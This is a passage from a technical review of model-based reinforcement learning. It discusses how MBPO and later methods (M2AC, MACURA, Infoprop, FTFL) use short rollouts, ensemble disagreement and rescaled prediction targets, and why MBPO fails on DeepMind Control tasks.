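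Refitting the model makes it even harder to credit the short rollouts. By the end of training on Hopper, the agent has collected 125,000 real transitions, many of them from policies close to the final one. If an earlier policy exploited an error, its failures are now part of the model's training data. We would expect a good match at the end from any Dyna loop that corrects its mistakes, whether or not exploitation occurred earlier in training.

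### How much the ensemble contributes

Elsewhere in the paper, Janner and colleagues credit "a combination of model ensembles with short model rollouts" with preventing exploitation. This claim is more cautious than crediting short rollouts alone, and it fits the experiment better because the tested policy had trained with both.

*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) tested the ensemble's contribution by running MBPO on Humanoid with four kinds of model, using eight random seeds for each. The models were deterministic or probabilistic networks, used either singly or in an ensemble of seven. The probabilistic ensemble did much better than the other three, and the paper reports a similar pattern on the other MuJoCo tasks. Short rollouts alone were therefore not enough for good performance.

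The probabilistic ensemble and the single deterministic network had similar mean squared errors, so better predictions do not explain the difference. However, the error in the predicted value of the next state was much smaller with the ensemble. The paper traces this to the critic's Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly its estimates can change as the state changes. If the model misplaces the hopper's torso by 0.01 metres, the value is off by 1 point when the critic's estimate changes by 100 points per metre, and by 10 points when it changes by 1,000 points per metre.

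According to this explanation, an ensemble's varied and noisy predictions smooth the critic. SAC trains on many slightly different next states for similar actions, so the critic can't assign a very high value to one and a very low value to its neighbour. The paper tests this by training MBPO with one deterministic network and smoothing the critic directly, either by limiting the weights of the value network or by training it on small perturbations of the state chosen to do the most harm. On five MuJoCo tasks, the single network with a smoothed critic did better than the probabilistic ensemble.

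This matters for exploitation because training favors actions that lead to sharp peaks in the critic's estimates. If a small prediction error puts a predicted state on such a peak, an ordinary action looks excellent. A smooth critic makes this less likely at any rollout length. But the paper measured performance and value errors, not the gap between the return predicted under the model and the real return, so it doesn't show that the weaker models failed because of exploitation.

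An experiment could separate the effects of ensembling and rollout length by training policies with one network and with an ensemble, each on short and long rollouts, and tracking both returns throughout. Existing results cover parts of this design. Long rollouts hurt performance with an ensemble, and single networks did worse than ensembles on short rollouts, so MBPO seems to need short rollouts and either an ensemble or some other way of smoothing the critic.

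The published plot also covers only Hopper, whose actions have three dimensions. One reviewer of Janner and colleagues' paper guessed that exploitation would grow quickly with the number of action dimensions, since each one gives the policy another way to search for model errors. Janner and colleagues responded by adding Humanoid, which has 17. The Humanoid results strengthened the case for the method's performance, but apart from the general remark about underestimation, the paper doesn't report how model and real returns compare on that task. Success on these tasks also doesn't guarantee success on similar ones. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) found no settings that made MBPO work consistently on hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, two tasks from another set of simulated environments.

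## Cutting or discarding rollouts where the model is uncertain

MBPO sets its rollout length by how long training has run. At epoch 60 on Hopper, every rollout lasts up to eight steps, whether it starts in a familiar stride or in a stumble the agent has recorded only twice. The model's predictions probably stay accurate for more than eight steps in the stride and for fewer in the stumble. Because accuracy varies from state to state, Frauenknecht and colleagues argue for asking where to trust a model.

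The agent can't measure the model's error in a state it has never visited, so the usual substitute is disagreement among the networks of the ensemble. Several algorithms based on MBPO use this disagreement to discard synthetic transitions or to end a rollout early.

### Keeping the transitions with the least disagreement

Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, found that MBPO's performance dropped quickly when they lengthened its rollouts or added noise to the environment. Their algorithm, M2AC (masked model-based actor-critic), generates synthetic transitions in much the same way but stores only some of them:

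1. From each state in a batch, it takes one step in the model, using a randomly chosen network for each prediction.
2. It scores each transition by the KL divergence between the chosen network's prediction and the combined prediction of the other networks. This score is called One-vs-Rest.
3. It ranks the transitions by score and stores the fraction w with the lowest scores.
4. It reduces each stored reward by 0.001 times the score.
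5. It repeats these steps from the predicted states until the rollouts reach their maximum length.

The fraction w shrinks with each step of a rollout. With a maximum rollout length of 10, M2AC stores about 45% of the transitions at the first step and 5% at the tenth, or 181 and 18 transitions for a batch of 400 rollouts.

By default, M2AC continues a rollout even after discarding one of its transitions. Pan and colleagues also tried stopping rollouts at that point, which was faster but gave worse results, mainly because the stored data were less varied. Transitions after a discarded one can still be useful, because SAC can learn from any accurate transition, no matter how the rollout reached the transition's starting state. But that predicted state may be physically impossible, and then the networks' agreement on what happens next is little reason to trust the prediction.

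The theory behind M2AC considers a hybrid rollout, which follows the model until it reaches a rejected state and action and then switches to the real environment. Its value differs from the policy's real value by at most

[ 2r_max ε / (1−γ) ] × (w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + …)

where ε is the largest model error among accepted transitions and w_t is the probability that the rollout is still in the model at step t. Suppose γ = 0.99, the maximum reward is 1 and ε = 0.01. If the rollout always spends ten steps in the model, the limit is about 19 points of return. If it has only a 50% chance of still being in the model at each of those steps, the limit is half as large. Unlike the bounds of Janner and colleagues, this one doesn't depend on how far the policy has moved from an older one.

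The designer can't measure ε, so M2AC controls the proportion of model data instead. The main weakness of this approach is that ranking fixes how many transitions M2AC keeps, regardless of how good they are. M2AC keeps 45% of first-step predictions and discards the rest, whether they are all poor or all accurate.

Pan and colleagues tested maximum rollout lengths of 1, 4, 7 and 10 on four MuJoCo tasks, with seven runs each. With one-step rollouts, M2AC and MBPO performed about equally well. As rollouts got longer, MBPO rapidly got worse, while M2AC maintained its performance and sometimes improved. They then added random noise to the agent's actions. On half-cheetah, M2AC was insensitive to rollout length even at the highest noise level. On Walker2d, M2AC's return fell as rollouts got longer, but MBPO learned hardly anything.

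In these tests, MBPO used a fixed rollout length on every task, whereas Janner and colleagues had tuned a schedule for each. Pan and colleagues justify this by arguing that nobody knows the best length in advance for a real application. The results are therefore good evidence that M2AC tolerates a badly chosen length, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned MBPO. When Frauenknecht and colleagues later reimplemented M2AC, a tuned MBPO could compete with it, and M2AC was often unstable even though they had spent the most effort tuning it.

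The reward penalty is a separate matter from the filter. On a noisy version of half-cheetah, a coefficient of 0.001 worked better than 0 or 0.01, and Pan and colleagues attribute the worse result at 0 to model exploitation. Frauenknecht and colleagues object that a penalty can discourage the agent from visiting uncertain states in the real environment, where it would collect the data that the model lacks. Discarding a transition doesn't lower the estimated value of reaching it, so it has less of this effect. (Larger penalties make more sense with a fixed dataset, where the agent can't collect more data anyway.)

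### Stopping at the edge of a trusted set

MACURA, the algorithm of Frauenknecht and colleagues, replaces the ranking with a threshold. A rollout continues while it stays in a trusted set of states, where the networks' disagreement about the result of the policy's action is below the threshold. When the disagreement reaches the threshold, MACURA discards that transition and ends the rollout.

A return bound motivates this rule. Let Δ be the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions within the trusted set, and let T be the last step before either the real or the simulated rollout leaves the set. If both start from the same recorded state, then

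real return ≥ model return − 2r_max Δ × (1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … + (T+1)γᵀ)

With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and Δ = 0.01, the penalty for ten steps is about 1.0. The policy can earn at most 9.6 in those steps, so the bound is informative. For 100 steps, the penalty is about 54 out of a maximum return of 63. Small errors accumulate even inside the trusted set, which is why MACURA also limits every rollout to ten steps.

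Unlike the returns in the earlier theorems, the two in this bound include only the rewards between the recorded starting state and step T. A policy could collect more reward in that stretch, in both the model and reality, and still fall over just afterwards. The critic has to estimate the rewards after the cut, and the theorem doesn't cover the critic's errors. The algorithm also can't detect when the real rollout would have left the set, so it checks only the simulated one and assumes that the two stay close together.

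### Measuring disagreement between two Gaussians

Each network predicts a Gaussian, and MACURA measures how much these Gaussians differ using the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence has a simple formula, so calculating it for every synthetic transition takes little compute.

For two networks that predict one number, with means μ_A and μ_B and standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, the calculation first constructs a Gaussian C between them:

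σ_C² = 2 / (1/σ_A² + 1/σ_B²)

μ_C = (σ_C²/2) × (μ_A/σ_A² + μ_B/σ_B²)

The mean μ_C lies closer to the more confident prediction. The divergence is the average of the two KL divergences from A to C and from B to C, where

KL(A‖C) = ln(σ_C/σ_A) + [σ_A² + (μ_A − μ_C)²] / (2σ_C²) − ½

If the standard deviations are equal, the average KL divergence reduces to (μ_A − μ_B)² / (8σ²). For example, if one network predicts a torso height of 1.00 metres and another predicts 1.40, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, then C has a mean of 1.20 and the same standard deviation. Each KL divergence is 0.2² / (2 × 0.02²) = 50, so their average is also 50.

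| Prediction A (mean ± standard deviation) | Prediction B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 ± 0.10 | 1.21 ± 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.40 ± 0.02 | 50 |
| 1.20 ± 0.10 | 1.20 ± 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1.200 ± 0.0001 | 1.201 ± 0.0001 | 12.5 |

In the third row, the networks predict the same height but different amounts of noise, which also raises the divergence. The last row shows a weakness the measure shares with total variation distance. The predictions differ by only a millimetre, but both networks predict so little noise that the divergence is 2,500 times higher than in the first row, where the predictions differ by two centimetres. MACURA could therefore end a rollout because of an error too small to matter.

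With seven networks there are 21 pairs, and MACURA averages the divergence over all of them.

### Setting the threshold

Disagreement has no natural scale, so MACURA sets its threshold from the data. Every rollout starts in a recorded state, where the model should be fairly reliable. After the first prediction of each batch of rollouts, MACURA finds the 95th percentile of the disagreement across the batch. It averages this value over all the batches so far and multiplies the average by a scaling factor ξ to get the threshold.

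The threshold falls during training as the model improves, so the test becomes stricter. On Humanoid, two fixed thresholds made learning unstable at different stages. But MACURA still compares each prediction with others from the same model, so if ξ = 1, about 95% of first-step predictions will pass even when the model is poor everywhere.

The percentile and the ten-step limit are the same for every task, so ξ is the only setting of the rollout rule that needs tuning. Frauenknecht and colleagues consider this much easier than designing a schedule. A fairly wide range of values worked on Humanoid, but the values they chose for different tasks run from 0.3 on Walker2d to 30 on Hopper, so a designer can't just copy the value from one task to the next. They advise starting with ξ = 1, lowering it if learning is unstable early on and raising it if instability appears later.

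Setting the uncertainty threshold too high lets the policy exploit the model, but setting it too low also destabilises learning. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that a strict threshold leaves only a narrow range of synthetic data, which the critic then overfits.

### How much MACURA improves on MBPO

Frauenknecht and colleagues compared MACURA with MBPO, M2AC and SAC on five MuJoCo tasks, with five runs each. MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO and M2AC on most tasks, especially Ant and Humanoid, and its final performance matched or exceeded SAC's. It also did better on three noisy versions of half-cheetah, but MACURA and M2AC both failed on humanoid-stand.

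Part of MACURA's lead came from how it explores. In the main comparison, MACURA added pink noise to its actions in the real environment, while MBPO and M2AC acted without noise. Pink noise is correlated over time, so the agent tries a variation for several steps in a row instead of jittering. With pink noise and a tuned rollout schedule, MBPO could match MACURA in some environments. Without any noise, MACURA was still the best of the three in most environments, so the rollout rule does seem to help, though by less than the main comparison suggests.

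In experiments on Humanoid that tested MACURA's parts separately, replacing the threshold with M2AC's ranking made performance much worse. Keeping the threshold but measuring disagreement by One-vs-Rest made training diverge. MACURA also adjusts the number of SAC updates to the amount of synthetic data, and removing that feature hurt performance only moderately.

On Walker2d, MBPO used one-step rollouts throughout. M2AC's average rollout length was also constant, because it discards a fixed share of transitions. MACURA's rollouts were short at first and grew as the model improved. Their average length could be below one step, because MACURA can reject the first prediction.

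### Removing the variance that the ensemble adds

MBPO, M2AC and MACURA all pick a network at random for each prediction. This makes it harder for a policy to exploit any one network, but it also distorts the data, because the variance of the sampled states is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose the hopper's height after one step has a true variance of 0.01, and every network predicts that variance correctly, but the networks' means differ with a variance of 0.01. The sampled heights then have a variance of 0.02, twice the true value. If the variance accumulates from step to step, as in a random walk, it reaches 2 after 100 steps instead of 1.

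Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called Infoprop that removes this excess. For a single number, each step works as follows:

1. Combine the networks' predictions into one Gaussian with mean m and variance V, giving more weight to the more confident networks. V estimates the environment's own randomness.
2. Calculate D, the average squared distance between the networks' means and m. D estimates the epistemic error.
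3. Draw a sample x from a randomly chosen network.
4. Calculate K = V / (V + D), then draw the next state from a Gaussian with mean m + K(x − m) and variance (1 − K)V.

This is a Kalman update, a standard way to estimate a signal from a noisy measurement. In the example, V and D are both 0.01, so K = 0.5. If m = 1.20 and the sampled network gives x = 1.30, Infoprop draws the next height from a Gaussian with mean 1.25 and variance 0.005. Over many samples, the variance of the next height is 0.5² × 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.01, so the excess is gone.

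Drawing directly from a Gaussian with mean m and variance V would give the same distribution of states. The longer route is useful because (1 − K)V measures the uncertainty left about the true next state once the model's sample is known. If the networks agree perfectly, D = 0 and K = 1, so no uncertainty is left. Infoprop converts the remaining variance into entropy in bits and sums it along the rollout to estimate how far model error has corrupted the rollout.

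Infoprop sets two entropy limits for each number in the state and ends a rollout when any of them is exceeded. The single-step limit is the 99th percentile of the entropy over the recorded data. The limit for the whole rollout is 100 times the 1st percentile, or roughly the corruption that 100 exceptionally good predictions would cause. MACURA limits accumulated error only through its ten-step cap. Because Infoprop checks each number separately, its single-step limit can reject more than 1% of recorded transitions. A hopper's state has 11 numbers, so if they exceeded their limits independently, about 10% of recorded transitions would fail.

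The entropy score can miss large disagreements between the networks, because the remaining variance (1 − K)V can never exceed V. Suppose that in one state, five networks predict heights of 0.7, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.005. The remaining standard deviation is only 0.005. In a second state, they predict heights evenly spaced from 1.19 to 1.21, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the remaining standard deviation is 0.007. Infoprop would therefore rate the first state as safer, although its predictions span a metre. MACURA's measure would give the first state a very large score. Infoprop avoids the problem in theory by assuming that the networks don't underestimate the environment's noise in the region where it uses the model, but networks can be overconfident in unfamiliar states.

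Infoprop's synthetic data looked much more realistic than MBPO's. Frauenknecht and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper for 120,000 real steps and plotted one of the 11 numbers in Hopper's state over many rollouts. MBPO's predictions spread widely within 11 steps, while Infoprop's stayed consistent over rollouts of up to 100 steps. Within the MBPO framework, Infoprop matched or outperformed MACURA on four tasks, using the same percentiles and multiplier on all of them. It clearly outperformed MBPO, and its rollouts were longer than those of earlier methods on every task except Ant.

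More accurate data didn't always produce a better policy. On Hopper, tightening the single-step limit from its standard value to the 97th percentile gave the best data but unstable returns, while loosening it made learning more stable. On Humanoid, performance became unstable late in training, even though the synthetic data still matched the real data. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the critic overfitted. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the actor and critic networks, made learning on Hopper stable even with the strict limit.

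### Choosing rollout lengths without an uncertainty threshold

*On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* treats choosing settings as a separate reinforcement learning problem. Its method, AutoMBPO, uses a second agent to adjust four settings while MBPO trains: the rollout length, the share of real data in SAC's batches, how often the model is refitted, and the number of policy updates. The second agent's observations include the amount of real data, the model's error on held-out transitions, the critic's loss, the recent change in the policy, and the current return. Each of its episodes is a full MBPO training run.

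*On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also derives an error bound for a simplified algorithm that mixes real and synthetic data. Synthetic data reduce the error caused by having too few training samples, because a model can generate any number of them, but they add error when the model is inaccurate. As real data accumulate, the shortage of samples becomes less serious, so the share of real data should rise. MBPO instead keeps that share at 5% throughout. The paper reports that the learned schedules agreed with this analysis and that MBPO performed significantly better with them on several control tasks.

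AutoMBPO can respond to how training is going, but it still uses one rollout length for a whole stage of training, regardless of differences between states. It needs even more training runs than tuning a schedule by hand, so on a physical robot it would be worthwhile only if the learned schedule also worked on other tasks.

Another option is to make each prediction more accurate so that long rollouts become safer. Fröhlich and colleagues (2021) do this in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* by anchoring rollouts to recently recorded trajectories. Their method starts from the recorded next state and uses the model only to predict the effect of deviating from the recording:

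predicted next state = recorded next state + model(new state, new action) − model(recorded state, recorded action)

Suppose the hopper's torso rose to 1.23 metres in the recording, but the model predicts 1.26 for the same state and action. If the new policy pushes harder and the model predicts 1.30, the corrected prediction is 1.23 + 1.30 − 1.26 = 1.27, which removes the model's error of 0.03. If the policy repeats the recorded actions, the rollout reproduces the recording, however inaccurate the model is.

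This works even when every network makes the same mistake, which a disagreement threshold can't detect. But it assumes the model's error is similar for the recorded action and the new one. If the harder push makes the foot slip, the error may be different and the correction could make the prediction worse. The method therefore needs fresh data from a policy close to the current one.

Double Horizon MBPO (December 2025) uses rollouts of two lengths. It first runs a long rollout from old recorded states to reach states that the current policy would visit. It then starts rollouts from those states to train the policy. These are short because gradients become unstable when propagated through many model steps. This method addresses the mismatch between the old data and the current policy, but it doesn't identify where the model's predictions are wrong, so an error in the long rollout can still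 give the short ones an unrealistic starting point.

### Cutting the model's own training rollouts

Some models learn by predicting many steps in a row, using each prediction as input for the next and including the error at every step in the loss. This prepares them for long rollouts, but early in training the later predictions are so poor that they waste computation and can cause bad updates to the model.

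In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) use a model with a shared recurrent network and five separate output networks, called heads. After a warm-up period, a training rollout ends when the heads' disagreement, measured as the variance of their predictions, exceeds a threshold, though never before the fourth step. They set the threshold to the typical disagreement at the second step of a rollout, measured towards the end of the warm-up.

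They tested the method on about 6 million recorded transitions from a simulation of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. The errors below are in standard deviations of the data. For the last two rows, the final column gives the number of prediction steps needed to match the 32-step accuracy of the first row.

| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Prediction steps in training |
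|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Ended by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive method saved 72% of the prediction steps and had the lowest error over 160 steps. Always using eight steps was better over the shorter range but worse over the longer one.

Zymla and colleagues also tested whether the disagreement itself mattered. They recorded the rollout lengths from an adaptive run, in order, and trained another model with the same lengths but no threshold. Its accuracy was the same to within the variation between runs, so the benefit came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them over time. Disagreement was useful for finding a good schedule automatically, but it wouldn't have been needed if the schedule were already known.

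The method averages disagreement over a batch and cuts the whole batch at once, so this doesn't refute the argument for varying trust by state. But it suggests testing MACURA by assigning its rollout lengths to starting states at random and measuring how much performance falls. If performance hardly fell, MACURA's gain would come from the schedule of rollout lengths and not from knowing where the model is accurate.

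Zymla and colleagues trained policies on the more accurate world model, but it made no clear difference. As with Infoprop, lower prediction error didn't necessarily lead to a better policy.

### Whether disagreement tracks error

All the disagreement thresholds rest on the assumption that the networks disagree where their predictions are wrong. Frauenknecht and colleagues tested this most directly, on a simulated pendulum whose true dynamics they knew. They recorded ten trajectories of 170 steps each, trained an ensemble on them, and compared its disagreement with its actual error across a grid of angles and speeds. They measured the error by an upper bound on total variation distance, because the distance itself has no simple formula here. MACURA's disagreement measure and the error were both low near the recorded trajectories and rose further away.

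One-vs-Rest did much worse on the same ensemble. Its scores were noisy, and it was overconfident around the upright resting position, where the true error was high. The controller was trying to reach that position, so errors there would be especially harmful.

The noise comes partly from the random choice of network. Suppose that four networks predict a height of 1.2 metres, a fifth predicts 1.6, and all have a standard deviation of 0.1. One-vs-Rest gives a score of 8 if it picks the fifth network but only 0.44 if it picks one of the others. MACURA's measure is 0.8 whichever network is picked. One-vs-Rest makes some sense because M2AC may store the chosen network's prediction, so if the fifth network is wrong, M2AC rejects the transition that it should. But if the fifth network is the only one that is right, M2AC will probably keep the wrong predictions.

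Pan and colleagues found that One-vs-Rest worked better than two alternatives in M2AC, but the same score made MACURA diverge. These results are compatible because M2AC uses the score to rank transitions, while MACURA compares it with a threshold. Ranking works as long as the score puts most of the better transitions ahead of most of the worse ones, but thresholding depends on the score's size in each state.

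The pendulum result is encouraging but limited evidence, because the task has a two-dimensional state, smooth dynamics and no contact with the ground, and the test used a single controller. Policy performance on harder tasks is only indirect evidence that disagreement tracks model error, since a filter could help for other reasons, such as changing the amount or variety of the synthetic data. Even where disagreement tracks error well, the match may weaken as the policy is optimised. A filter removes many of the errors on which the networks disagree, but a policy trained on the remaining transitions can still gain from errors on which they agree.

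Networks trained on the same data can make the same error. If the recordings contain no failed leap, all five networks may overrate the leap, and resampling the data doesn't help. If they predict heights between 1.19 and 1.21 metres and the hopper ends up at 0.80 metres, their disagreement is about 0.01 metres while the error is 0.40 metres. Infoprop's analysis explicitly assumes that such shared bias is negligible.

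An error that all the networks share can still be detected, because training pushes a network that is too simple to fit the data to predict a larger variance. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas et al., 2020) shows that this predicted variance can reveal an inadequate model that measures of disagreement miss. MACURA's measure doesn't use this signal and can even hide it. When two networks predict the same standard deviation σ, their divergence is (μ_A − μ_B)² / (8σ²), which falls as they both predict more noise. If the hopper's foot may either grip or slip, all the networks may predict the same broad Gaussian, and MACURA will trust them because they agree. But predicted variance can't distinguish an inadequate model from an environment that really is noisy, so using it can mean distrusting an accurate model. For the leap, where there are no data to fit, neither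 signal gives a reliable warning.

In a Dyna loop, an agent can check its uncertainty measure with little extra work. Just before each refit, it has a batch of real transitions from recent policies that the model has not yet been trained on. Comparing the networks' disagreement on these transitions with their actual errors would show whether the measure is reliable in the states the policy now visits. The check would not cover states that the policy reaches only in the model.

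## When synthetic data harms learning for other reasons

Discarding doubtful transitions helps only if the remaining ones are good enough to learn from. MBPO, M2AC and MACURA all failed on humanoid-stand, a DeepMind Control Suite (DMC) task in which a simulated human figure has to stand upright. DMC uses the same physics engine as the Gym tasks for which MBPO is known. On humanoid-stand, the model's errors make every policy look worse than it is, so a policy has little to exploit.

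### One hopper, two benchmarks

An early sign of trouble came from the hopper task. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) ran several algorithms on both the Gym and DMC versions, with 30 random seeds. The DMC hopper has an extra joint and earns between 0 and 1 point per step. Its episodes last 1,000 steps even if it falls over at the start.

Besides SAC and MBPO, they tested aligned latent models (ALM), which Ghugare and colleagues introduced in 2022. ALM converts each state into a learned list of numbers, trains a model to predict the next list, and improves its policy on rollouts made of these lists. In Gym, both model-based methods did as well as SAC or better. In DMC, SAC struggled but learned something, while neither model-based method earned any reward, even after moderate tuning.

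A hopper that falls in DMC earns nothing for the rest of the episode, so much of its early data is of little use for learning to hop. Gym ends the episode when the hopper falls. To test whether this difference explained the failure in DMC, Voelcker and colleagues removed Gym's rule. MBPO then did badly, but ALM and SAC did about as well as before. Since ALM failed in DMC, the lack of this rule can't be the whole explanation.

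### Training with and without the model's data

*Stealing That Free Lunch*, by Brett Barkley and David Fridovich-Keil, extended the comparison to six Gym tasks and fifteen DMC tasks, with six seeds each. They wrote a faster version of MBPO that uses only one-step rollouts. They estimate that six of the DMC tasks would have taken 104 days on one graphics processor with the original code, compared with about four days with theirs. Such long run times may explain why the problem went unnoticed for years.

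They ran MBPO and ALM with and without synthetic data. Without synthetic data, MBPO is SAC, while ALM trains its policy on real transitions.

In Gym, one-step MBPO learned faster than SAC and reached higher returns on all six tasks. In DMC, with the same settings, it did no better than a random policy on six of the fifteen tasks (seven, according to the follow-up paper). On the others, it either matched SAC or learned more slowly. ALM also failed on six DMC tasks, but performed well on them without its synthetic data. The two methods differ in their models, policies and ways of exploring, so a quirk of one algorithm is unlikely to explain the failures.

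For the MBPO comparison, the paper's text lists one update per real step for SAC and 20 for MBPO, but its table of settings lists 20 for both. If the text is right, the two methods differed in update frequency as well as data, and frequent updates alone can destabilise a critic.

Another experiment varied the share of synthetic transitions in each training batch, which is a more direct test if the number of updates stayed the same. A larger share lowered the final return on both hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, and on humanoid-stand even a small share severely reduced it.

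### Errors on the training data itself

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the model's error as a percentage:

error = 100 × ‖prediction − truth‖ / ‖truth‖

The prediction and the truth are vectors containing the next state and the reward, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%.

The error settled well below 25% in all six Gym tasks but above 25% in the DMC tasks where MBPO failed, and it was above 100% for the hopper. These are errors on recorded transitions, including those used to train the model, so they don't come from the new policy reaching unfamiliar states. Errors also can't compound, because the rollouts are only one step long.

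This percentage can hide a serious error in the reward, because the reward is only one number in the list. Suppose the state vector has a norm of 20 and the reward is 0.8. A model that predicts the state perfectly but predicts a reward of 0 has an error of only 4%, although the agent would learn nothing about which states are good.

### Remedies that failed

*Stealing That Free Lunch* tried several ways to close the gap:

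- **Tuning.** The researchers changed the size of the networks, their learning rate, how often and how long they trained, and the number of rollouts. None of 441 runs on hopper-stand and humanoid-stand led to lasting improvement, even when the model's error fell. In the first 279 runs, all on hopper-stand, the best return was a brief 93, compared with an average of 300 for SAC after the same 50,000 steps.
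- **Layer normalisation in the critic.** This made the critic's estimates less extreme, but MBPO still didn't consistently beat SAC.
- **Resetting the model.** Restarting its networks every 20,000 steps made no visible difference.
- **Resetting SAC's networks.** This helped on three tasks, and on the two with a four-legged robot MBPO then outperformed ordinary SAC by a wide margin. But SAC with the same resets did better still.

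They also replaced the learned model with the simulator, restarted from recorded states. MBPO could then learn on tasks where it had previously failed, but on four of the six tasks tested it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC. A perfect model has no errors to exploit, so that shortfall must have another cause.

The paper concludes that the gap is fundamental and that modern techniques can't fix it. The evidence didn't justify such a strong conclusion, because all 441 runs kept the same prediction targets for the model, and those targets turned out to be a large part of the problem.

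### Rewards that the model failed to learn

In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025, revised 2026), Barkley and Fridovich-Keil looked for the cause by training the model separately from the agent. They recorded the experience of successful SAC agents on humanoid-stand and Gym's Walker2d, then gave it to MBPO's networks gradually, as if an agent were still collecting it. This ruled out poor exploration as the cause of a poor model.

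On humanoid-stand, the recorded rewards were often well above 0, but the model's predicted rewards clustered around 0. MBPO's networks predict both the reward and the change in state, and learn both through a single loss. MBPO rescales the networks' inputs to a common range but not their targets, so targets that vary widely can dominate the loss.

Suppose the loss is a plain sum of squared errors. If a joint's velocity typically changes by 5 in a step, a network that ignores this change has a squared error of about 25. If the reward typically varies by 0.3, ignoring that variation adds only about 0.09 to the loss. Reducing the squared velocity error by 1% lowers the loss by 0.25, which is more than predicting the reward perfectly would. MBPO's actual loss divides each squared error by the variance that the network predicts for it, which should reduce the imbalance once those variances have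 adjusted, but evidently didn't reduce it enough.

The error then spreads to the critic, because 95% of its training data are synthetic. Suppose the figure stands well and earns 0.8 points per step in the real environment, for a true value of 80 with γ = 0.99. If the synthetic transitions give a reward of 0 in similar states, the average reward in the critic's data is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the estimated value is only 4. If the synthetic rewards are −0.1, the estimate is about −5.5. Standing no longer looks much better than lying on the floor, so the policy doesn't learn to stand, and the agent collects a narrower range of real experience.

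In some runs, the critic's estimates reached about −100 million. Biased rewards alone can't explain this, since even a reward of −0.1 at every step adds up to only −10. The critic must also have diverged, with each error in its estimates causing a larger one. Layer normalisation removed the worst of the divergence, but the critic's estimates often still settled near zero, as we would expect if the rewards were wrong.

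The fix is to rescale every target to mean 0 and variance 1 over the recorded data. The program recalculates the means and variances before each refit and converts predictions back to the original units when generating transitions. With this change, the error in predicted rewards fell almost to zero. In three online runs on humanoid-stand, the critic's estimates rose as the agent explored and the policy improved, but the agent still did worse than SAC.

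### Predicting the next state instead of the change

Like PETS, MBPO trains its networks to predict the change in state, s′ − s. This usually makes learning easier because most quantities change little in one step. For example, a network that predicts no change is already roughly right about the height of a torso.

When a quantity changes abruptly, its change can be harder to learn to predict than its next value. If a velocity has a variance of 1 and its values at successive steps have a correlation of ρ, the change has a variance of 2(1−ρ). This is 0.1 when ρ = 0.95, but 1.6 when ρ = 0.2, so in the second case the change varies more than the velocity. The network receives the current state as an input either way, so both targets contain the same information, and the choice affects only how easily the network learns.

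Even with rescaled targets, the model predicted a much larger variance on humanoid-stand than on Walker2d. MBPO draws each synthetic next state from the predicted distribution, so a large variance scatters these states. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil argue that this makes the predicted effects of untried actions unreliable, even where the one-step error looks small. When they trained the model to predict the next state s′ directly, the predicted variance fell sharply.

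The variances are probably in rescaled units, which would make this drop weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a height varies by 0.1 metres overall but changes by only 0.01 metres per step, and both versions of the model have an uncertainty of 0.005 metres. In rescaled units, the variance is 0.0025 for the height and 0.25 for the change, a hundredfold difference even though both versions are equally accurate. The effect on the policy's return is better evidence that direct prediction helps.

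### Both repairs together

The combined repair is called Fixing That Free Lunch (FTFL). Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested each part on the seven failing tasks, with three seeds per setting:

| What the networks predict | Original targets | Rescaled targets |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the state | Close to random (original MBPO) | Modest improvement, but low returns |
| Next state | Close to random | Strong returns on five of seven tasks |

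Direct prediction has almost no effect by itself, probably because the critic can't use accurate next states while the rewards are wrong. Rescaling alone makes the rewards usable, but the next-state predictions stay poor.

With the same settings on every task and six seeds per task, the repaired MBPO outperformed SAC on humanoid-stand, humanoid-walk, humanoid-run, quadruped-walk and quadruped-run. It also matched the original MBPO on the six Gym tasks. Larger networks improved the results further, but the paper is inconsistent about which tasks benefited. Its main text reports gains on the quadruped tasks, while its appendix reports gains only on the humanoid tasks.

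These results largely overturn the first paper's claim that the gap couldn't be fixed. The tests covered only the seven of the original fifteen tasks on which MBPO had failed, so they don't show that it now works throughout DMC. Voelcker and colleagues had independently observed the original failure on the hopper, but no one appears to have independently replicated the repairs yet.

### Why the hopper still fails

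On hopper-stand and hopper-hop, the repaired model learned the reward and had a lower variance, but the policy still stalled. The DMC hopper's state includes readings from touch sensors in its foot, and these readings change abruptly when the foot meets the ground. Each network predicts a single Gaussian, which models this abrupt change as badly as it models a foot that may either grip or slip. If a sensor is equally likely to read 0 or 4, about one in six samples from the best-fitting Gaussian is negative, which is impossible for a contact force.

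When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed these readings from the state, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop. The sensors therefore explain much of the failure on hopper-stand, but at least part of the failure on hopper-hop has a different cause. The earlier experiment with a perfect model supports this, because MBPO still did worse than SAC on the hopper when its predictions were perfect.

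### Why uncertainty filters and tests for exploitation miss this

On humanoid-stand, the model predicts little reward for anything, so the model return and the real return both stay low, and a plot of them shows no growing gap. Under the ranking-based definition, a model that predicted no reward anywhere would be trivial and therefore unexploitable, but the agent couldn't learn anything from it.

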